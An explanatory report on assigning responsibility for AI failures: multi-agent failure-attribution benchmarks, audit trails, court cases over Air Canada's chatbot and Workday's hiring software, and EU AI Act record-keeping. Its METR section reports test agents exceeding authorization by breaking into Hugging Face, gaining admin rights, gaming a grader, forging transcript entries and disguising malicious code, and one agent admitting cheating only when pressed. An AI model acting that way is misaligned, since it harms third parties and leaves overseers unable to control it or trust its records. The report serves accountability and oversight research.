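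*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, whereas a traditional program stops with an error message, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Code run by the team correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. From that answer alone, a reader could not tell whether the code was wrong or an agent had misused its result.

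### The decisive error

To assign blame, researchers start from a trace, the step-by-step record of what each part of a system received, did and sent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, proposed a definition of the mistake to look for, and later studies have mostly kept it. Let τ be the run that failed and τ′ the same run with one agent's mistake corrected at one step. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is a decisive error if

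Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The test is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened in a run that never took place. In the birthplace example, correcting the misreading would have produced the right answer, so the misreading is a decisive error. But if an agent later copied "Quincy" into the answer, that step was also a decisive error, because correcting it would have produced the right answer too. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still used the same rule.

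The result also depends on what one assumes about the steps after the correction. Suppose one agent in a travel service picks the wrong date and a later agent picks the wrong city. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the booking wrong, so neither would be decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the steps after the correction would also be correct. The first agent then gets all the blame, although the second agent's mistake alone would have made the booking wrong.

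### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures. They gave teams of agents real-world questions from two existing benchmarks and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. In 126 of these failures, software had assembled the team for that particular question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One.

Three experts divided up the logs and named one agent, one step and a reason for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until all three agreed. Then they checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was there. They based the labels on their reading of the logs and did not test them by rerunning the tasks with the mistake corrected.

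The team then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could find the same agent and step. It read the logs in three ways. In the "all-at-once" method, the model received the whole log and named the culprit. In "step-by-step", it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a decisive mistake. In "binary search", it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remained. These are the results when the model did not know the correct answer to the original question:

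| Method | Right agent, assembled teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but it was usually the least accurate for finding the step that caused it. On the assembled teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing. Giving the methods the correct answer to the task helped, but the highest step accuracy was still 25.5%. On the longest Magentic-One logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

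The methods were more useful when applied to many failures together. All three correctly identified the browser-operating agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a customer find out which agent caused a single wrong answer.

### What the agents received

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, such as its instructions and the messages it was answering. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these missing inputs make at least 21% of the benchmark's failures impossible to attribute reliably. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete traces. They come from Magentic-One, automatically assembled teams of agents and a programming system with a single agent. For the single-agent system,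 the benchmark attributes failures to functions such as planning and tool use.

The researchers' best method for reading a finished trace used an agent that could search the trace and look up details. With the full trace and the correct answer to the task, it correctly named the agent responsible in 66% of failures and the step in 30%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

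A deployer that combines agents from several suppliers may likewise see only the agents' outputs. A supplier could more easily find a fault in its own agent, but it has an incentive to attribute the failure to something else.

TraceElephant also lets an investigator restart a system from a suspected step with a change. This raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. Reruns are hard to interpret because the agents' answers vary. Suppose that a system succeeds in 30% of reruns from a certain step, and in 60% once someone corrects that step. With the same error rates as in the insurer example, an investigator would need

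n = [ (1.645 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.842 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.40)) ÷ 0.30 ]² ≈ 33

reruns with the correction and 33 without it, for every suspected step. And the correction would then be a cause only in the sense that it made success more likely.

### BLADE and current scores

Knowing which agent used whose output is not enough to find the agent that caused a failure. In the example of the presidents' birthplaces, the code's result was correct, but an agent misread it. BLADE, released in October 2026, therefore checks how each agent used what it received. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

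First, Jev estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For up to two of those sources, it then judges whether the agent used the information faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. Finally, Jev rereads the whole log with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be any step, including one that the earlier checks did not flag.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failures without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. They included the Who&When failures and a newer set, Who&When Pro, whose creators deliberately inserted an error into each run and so knew where it was. Guo and colleagues also ran seven other methods with Jev, including all-at-once:

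| Failures | All-at-once, right agent | All-at-once, right step | BLADE, right agent | BLADE, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled teams, natural errors | 64.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One, natural errors | 50.0% | 24.1% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Magentic-One, inserted errors | 80.4% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN (agents debate), inserted errors | 59.9% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
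| MetaGPT (agents work in sequence), inserted errors | 46.9% | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

BLADE's step accuracy averaged 57.6% over the five sets, 5.6 points better than all-at-once (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6 points). On Magentic-One's natural errors, however, BLADE found the correct step in only 18 of 58 cases, compared with 14 for all-at-once, and binary search did as well as BLADE.

Changing the model made more difference than changing the method. The all-at-once method found the right step in 13.5% of the assembled teams' failures when it used GPT-4o and in 50% when it used Jev. BLADE cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failures.

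For a real investigation, the most important comparison is between the two Magentic-One sets, where BLADE found 81% of inserted errors but only 31% of natural ones. Log length probably explains part of this gap, because BLADE's score on inserted errors fell to 56% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. In 636 of the benchmark's 811 Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator's own notes no longer matched the altered step, a clue that Guo and colleagues removed before testing. The labels may matter too, because researchers know where they inserted an error but have only the experts' opinion on where a natural one occurred.

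### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. Three specialists hired for the study examined 289 failed runs. Each worked alone and marked every step that had helped to cause the failure, giving a reason and describing what the agent should have done. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three specialists, 28% by two and 56% by only one.

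These figures probably overstate the disagreement about who was to blame. The specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict one would mark minor mistakes that the others ignored. When Chen and colleagues asked experts to name one agent and one step, first-round agreement was fairly high, at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

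Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a factual mistake, such as overlooking whether the code returned Braintree, which a colleague can correct. Other disagreements concern how the agents should have approached the task. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. Discussion can bring these experts to agree on one label, as in Who&When, but their agreement doesn't show that the other label was wrong.

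The benchmarks also use different rules for assigning responsibility. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under Who&When's rule, the research agent is responsible because it made the earliest decisive error. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. If two companies had supplied the agents, the choice of rule would determine which company was responsible for the failure. Reading the trace more carefully cannot settle which company is responsible, but a contract could, by stating in advance what each agent must check.

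Sometimes the fault lies in how people put the agents together. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 traces that identified 14 types of failure and found poor coordination and system design to be as harmful as the mistakes of individual models. A method that must always name an agent will name one even when the failure happened because the designer never assigned the job of checking.

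In and colleagues instead rank the steps by how many people marked them. They ran several language models three times each and ranked their answers in the same way. On a score where 1 means the same ranking as the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.44 on Magentic-One's failures, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that earlier results were poor because the benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability. Jev's results suggest that ability also mattered, since a different model did far better on the same single-answer benchmark, unless it had seen the published labels in training. A ranked list is still a better starting point for a court or regulator than one name, because several parties can share responsibility for a failure.

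### Better records

Even a perfect method can't find an error that the trace leaves out. Two proposals from 2026 set out what companies should record.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) concentrates on human decisions. In one of its invented scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint reaches the risk team months later. The team needs to know which version of the model was running, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. In many companies that information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. The proposed audit trail collects it in one chronological record, from the choice of the original model through testing and release to monitoring. It also records approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them.

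The trail is kept in a store that accepts new entries and makes any change to old ones detectable. The names or roles attached to each decision identify who is responsible. Shared identifiers would let a bank link its record to the model provider's. Ojewale and colleagues have published a working Python library as a proof of concept, and their scenarios illustrate how an investigator would use the records. This is weaker evidence than a trial in a company where staff are busy and may have reasons to leave things out of the records.

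In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) concentrate on what agents do once they are running. They argue that an auditor must be able to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their example is an agent that reads customer records and sends an email containing private information. A log might show both actions but omit that a safety check had blocked a first version of the email, or that a person had approved the second. The auditor then couldn't tell whether the second email was an ordinary retry or an attempt to get round the check.

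In this scheme, checking a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" can have three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, every case has the third result, however many other events the company records.

The auditor infers responsibility by following the chain from the user to the agent, then to any add-on the agent used, the tool and the outside service. The chain shows who passed work to whom, but not who made the mistake. In the birthplace example, a complete chain would lead from the code to the agent that read its output, but an auditor would still have to compare that output with what the agent wrote to find the misreading.

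Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log linked by hashes like PeerReview's, and a signed log that outsiders can check without trusting the company. They tested parts of the proposal separately. They found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects. Checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. In controlled experiments, they partly recovered information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing.

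A delay of 8.3 milliseconds is trivial next to the seconds a language model often takes to answer, so speed is a weak reason not to keep such records. Privacy is a stronger reason, because the inputs that helped so much in TraceElephant can contain private information. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what companies may collect and keep.

PeerReview's formula offers a partial solution because each link in its chain contains only a fingerprint of the entry's content. A company could give an auditor the whole chain but withhold the private text. It could later reveal just the disputed messages, and the auditor could check them against their fingerprints. The company would still have to store the text securely until the complaint period ended, and European Union law requires some logging in any case.

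### METR's reconstruction of the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant them to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what about 1,200 of them did. For the investigation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

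The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorised message board, on which the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

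These records show that about 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The idea of a decisive error doesn't help much here, because most of the 700 agents could probably have stayed out without stopping the attack. One agent did much of the coordinating before the attack, and in a sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. But it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

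Some of the causes lay in the test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands. The investigators found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and the shared software on OpenAI's system let agents find one another. OpenAI is the only party that can answer for the attack in Bovens's sense. Yet the agreed questions were mostly about the agents, and excluded the company's safeguards, the training that led to this behaviour and the company's own inquiry. OpenAI published a separate 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

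OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that the agents created on purpose. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to make their cheating look legitimate to an automatic grader, which they expected to read their transcripts. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

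The message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents changed old messages, but can't rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

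*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically, while OpenAI's transcripts had no such protection. The agents signed 429 messages, a small share of the total, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The post recommends linking the records with hashes and having a program outside the agents' control sign each one.

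The signing program's independence from the agents matters most, because these agents falsified entries before the system stored them. A hash chain would have preserved the falsified entry "SPOOFTEST" unchanged.

### How the investigators inferred motives

The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

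| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that graded the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

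For about 60 agents, the main reason was to understand the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, and say they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The investigators relied on AI for most of the analysis because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Their use of OpenAI's models would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part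 in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's reasoning is most convincing as evidence when it counts against the agent. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF" is Hugging Face. Passages like this are good evidence that the attack did not result from a misunderstanding of the task. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no similar effort to disguise their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which would give them less practice in making those thoughts look good to a grader.

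The absence of an aim from the agents' written reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. The investigators found only rare and mild signs that agents wanted to deceive people, which could mean that the agents had no such aim, that they didn't write it down, or that GPT-5.6 Sol missed it. The finding that no agent tried to alert a human doesn't rest on written reasoning alone, because an attempt would probably have appeared in the recorded actions.

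An agent's account of its actions can also depend on what it is asked. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced parts of the incident, one agent reported taking the reference answer from Hugging Face but admitted that this was cheating only when the researchers asked a follow-up question. The study also found that agents often considered whether they were being tested. They seldom suspected a test of their values, but those that did may have behaved better because of it, so their reasoning may not show what they would do elsewhere.

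Most of this evidence is also unavailable to outsiders. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 passages of original reasoning, so many of the quotations in METR's report are paraphrases. The originals are often clipped and full of private jargon, and even the investigators were unsure what some of them meant.

For these reasons, an agent's reasoning is best treated as a lead to check against its actions, just as the Who&When experts visited the websites instead of trusting an agent's account of them. An investigator can also change one factor and run the agent again. An OpenAI researcher had suggested to METR that the agents cooperated because training had taught them to work together in some situations. In the reproduction, the researchers added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying they had been trained to collaborate, and the agents asked one another for help much more often. The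 researchers call this crude evidence because an instruction is not the same as training, but the experiment tests the explanation in a way that reading more transcripts can't.

METR could not run such an experiment on the main model involved. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

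## Court cases over Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

Few claimants can get records like those METR examined, but some don't need them. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice, without finding out how the chatbot worked. But a lack of data has become a serious obstacle in *Mobley v. Workday*, a much larger US case in which job applicants allege that hiring software discriminated against them.

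### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

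In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took the airline to be saying that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It is a clear example of using a computer as a scapegoat. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

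Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should trust the other page more, or why they should have to check one part of its site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors reduced Moffatt's award by C$20.

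The tribunal didn't need to know why Air Canada's chatbot made its mistake, or whether it would have given the same answer twice, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and the airline's own page showed that the answer was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot contained a learned model. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

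The ruling is still about negligence, and Rivers did not say how much care would have been enough. A company that had tested its chatbot on 1,000 questions, found three wrong answers and corrected them would have a better defence than Air Canada offered. A claimant would also find it harder to win if no official page contradicted the chatbot's answer.

### The claim against Workday

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

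Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from his 1995 degree from a historically Black college. He also alleges that personality tests on the platform disadvantage people with depression.

The federal laws the plaintiff relies on prohibit discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether the agent uses people or software.

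Most software companies would not qualify. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical software company that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know the tool does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seems that nobody would be liable for it unless the seller counts as an agent.

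Lin dismissed two other parts of the case, finding that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened people who had already applied and did not find candidates, and that Mobley had given no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. The disparate impact claim remained, which alleges that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

As evidence of that, Lin accepted the run of rejections, since Workday was the common factor among many employers and industries. The plaintiffs, quoting a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of 100 applications had that chance independently,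 the probability that all would fail is

0.924^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But if the jobs were competitive and each application had only a 2% chance, the figure would be 0.98^100, or 13%. The rejections are a good reason to look at Workday's data, which is all Lin had to decide at that stage, but they are weak proof of discrimination.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other people who might have the same age discrimination claim, so that they could opt in to a "collective" (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic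 rejection.

Workday objected that it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and tells the employer whether the match is, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone rated "low" could count as not recommended. Workday also warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the large scale of the alleged discrimination is no reason to withhold notice.

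The order applied a lenient standard, close to plausibility, and its only direct effect was to allow the notices to be sent. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law lets only existing employees, not applicants, sue over disparate impact, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June she let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out that she also held that an agent can be directly liable under the state's law for its own discrimination.

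In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. This was the position in early December:

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| Can a screening company be liable as the employers' agent? | Yes, if the plaintiffs prove what they allege |
| Can applicants sue over the disparate impact of age screening? | Yes |
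| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed, but it can return if evidence emerges |
| Did the software score or reject these applicants? | Undecided |
| Do the tools put any protected group at a disadvantage? | Undecided |
| Can the applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally for age, with a hearing on 9 March 2027 |

Private lawsuits like this one now matter more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, had supported the agency theory in court. But in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

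### Proving disparate impact from outcomes

To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant difference in outcomes between groups, identify a specific practice and show that it caused the difference. Intent is irrelevant, and so is Workday's statement to Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. A tool without data on applicants' ages can still favour things that are more common among the young, such as recent qualifications.

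The first step is ordinary statistics. Suppose that 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones with similar qualifications apply for the same kind of job, and the software rates 240 of the older group "good" or better and 300 of the younger. The overall rate is 27%. If age made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the groups would be

√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.020

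or 2 percentage points. The actual gap is 6 points, which chance would produce only about once in 400 such comparisons. An expert can work this out without seeing a single weight in the model.

The expert does need to compare similar jobs. For example, the software might recommend 10% of applicants of every age at one employer and 50% at another. If 80% of older applicants apply to the first employer and 80% of younger applicants apply to the second, the combined rates are 18% for older applicants and 42% for younger ones, even though age made no difference at either employer.

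To show causation, the expert can compare employers that switched the features on with those that did not. If older applicants do 3 points worse than younger ones where the software is on and 1 point worse where it is off, the software may account for the other 2 points. Workday says the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a quick rejection as proof that AI was responsible. But it is weak evidence about disparate impact, because the statements come from people who joined the case after being turned down and include no younger applicants for comparison.

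The calculation requires each applicant's score, age, qualifications and job. In 2025, Lin expected these to be available. Workday stores the applications, can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with their consent, can look up individual scores. Its contracts prohibit it from reading applicants' confidential data except under a court order. Where employers had not asked for an age, a graduation year could be used instead.

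In its November filings, however, Workday said that the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, so their expert had not analysed age and had declined to give an opinion on causation. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the great majority of the 15,000. Bot Mutiny, which reported the filings, notes that these are Workday's arguments and that the court has made no such findings. If Workday is right, the age claim could fail because the plaintiffs lack a table of scores and graduation years, regardless of how well anyone understands the model.

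Employers with thousands of applicants could also run this comparison themselves. Brian Patterson, a lawyer at Bracewell (2025), says that most AI tools are black boxes that make the required bias testing "nearly impossible". That may be true for a firm that fills ten posts a year, but it is too pessimistic for these larger employers.

### Suing the deployer or the provider

Suing the deployer, as Moffatt did, has advantages for someone with a small loss. Moffatt knew who had given the advice and didn't have to find out who built the chatbot. The tribunal's fees were C$125, and no lawyer appeared for Moffatt. Holding the deployer liable also puts pressure on the company that chose the system and could have compared its answers with its own policies. If a supplier was at fault, the deployer can try to recover the money from it.

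Mobley could hardly have used this route. He would have needed more than 100 lawsuits, each based on a single rejection, which cannot prove a pattern. Each employer might have known as little about the model as he did. Workday is the only company connected to all of his applications, and if its model is biased, one correction would apply for every employer that uses it. This is the best argument for holding the provider liable, and a partial answer to the problem of many hands.

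Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the features, and the customer's own recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Workday concludes that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it acted as an agent. The law firm Seyfarth, commenting on the 2024 ruling, also doubts that most employers would say they delegate hiring decisions.

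Hiring software can in effect reject applicants even when a recruiter makes the final decision. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 450, even if the recruiter later clicks "decline" for each one. If the recruiter reads all 500 and ignores the ranking, the software has rejected nobody. Records of which applications recruiters opened, and in what order, would help distinguish these cases. Whether the software rejected applicants may well differ between employers, so Workday's objection to a single trial is stronger than its claim to have made no decisions.

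Lin thought in 2025 that the plaintiffs could use common evidence to show how the software works and how much employers' preferences determine its results. She formed that view before the parties had exchanged most of their evidence, and she will examine the question more strictly in March.

The two routes can also be combined. An employer does not escape liability by delegating its hiring, and the Duane Morris lawyers warn against assuming that responsibility ends with the supplier.

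### What contracts can change

The disclaimers that Nissenbaum criticised mainly determine how the provider and deployer divide a loss. For example, a provider's terms might promise nothing about accuracy and limit its liability to one year's fees, say $50,000. If the deployer then had to pay rejected applicants $2 million, it could recover at most $50,000 from the provider. The applicants never agreed to those terms, so the disclaimer would not normally prevent them from suing either company.

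The Duane Morris lawyers therefore advise employers to check what their suppliers guarantee, who pays if an applicant sues, and whether the employer has a right to audit the tool.

A company can also try to limit its liability to the person who used its system. Air Canada argued that its tariff, which is its contract with passengers, protected it from Moffatt's claim. Rivers rejected this defence because the airline had not supplied the relevant part of the tariff, so the case doesn't show whether such a term would work. It also doesn't show what would happen if the chatbot had carried a warning that its answers might be wrong. A warning could make it less reasonable to rely on an answer, but a company that offers a chatbot to answer customers' questions would have trouble arguing that customers shouldn't believe the answers.

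Workday's ban on reading applicants' data protects their privacy but makes it harder for the company to look for bias across its customers. With that data, Workday could compare outcomes at thousands of employers, including those too small to test the software on their own. Customers could agree to let Workday use scores and graduation years for this purpose, with names removed, and could ask to see the results.

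## European Union law on records, suppliers and compensation

Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained in *Mobley v. Workday* contain no ages, so the age discrimination claim could fail. Two European Union laws are meant to make evidence easier to get. The AI Act requires companies to keep records about certain AI systems and lets authorities inspect those records. The Product Liability Directive lets some injured people claim compensation and obtain evidence from the companies they sue.

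### Records under the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, watching for cheating in exams and sorting emergency calls. Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, and AI used as a safety component in these products can also be high-risk. Most duties fall on the system's "provider". The text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. This is normally the seller of the finished system, even if another company hosts the model inside it.

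Article 12 of the AI Act, quoted in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The Act lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the start and end of each use. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each inference and giving every dataset and training run an identifier, so that someone can trace an unwanted output to the data behind it.

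According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must keep technical documents, including test results, for 10 years.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no number. The provider chooses a measure and declares the system's accuracy in the instructions for deployers. The instructions must also cover the system's purpose, its known risks, any changes the provider has planned, and how to collect and read the logs. A declared figure gives later auditors a fixed baseline, so they need far fewer labelled requests, as in the insurer example.

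Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, for as long as it is in use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists five duties for deployers under Article 26: they must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute and most of the others as duties of care, which a deployer can meet even if harm occurs.

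### Suppliers and deployers under Article 25

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes one substantially, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A company that used a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency calls, for example, would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to test and document a system it might know little about. The original provider must supply information and technical access unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it could do in one sentence of the chatbot's terms.

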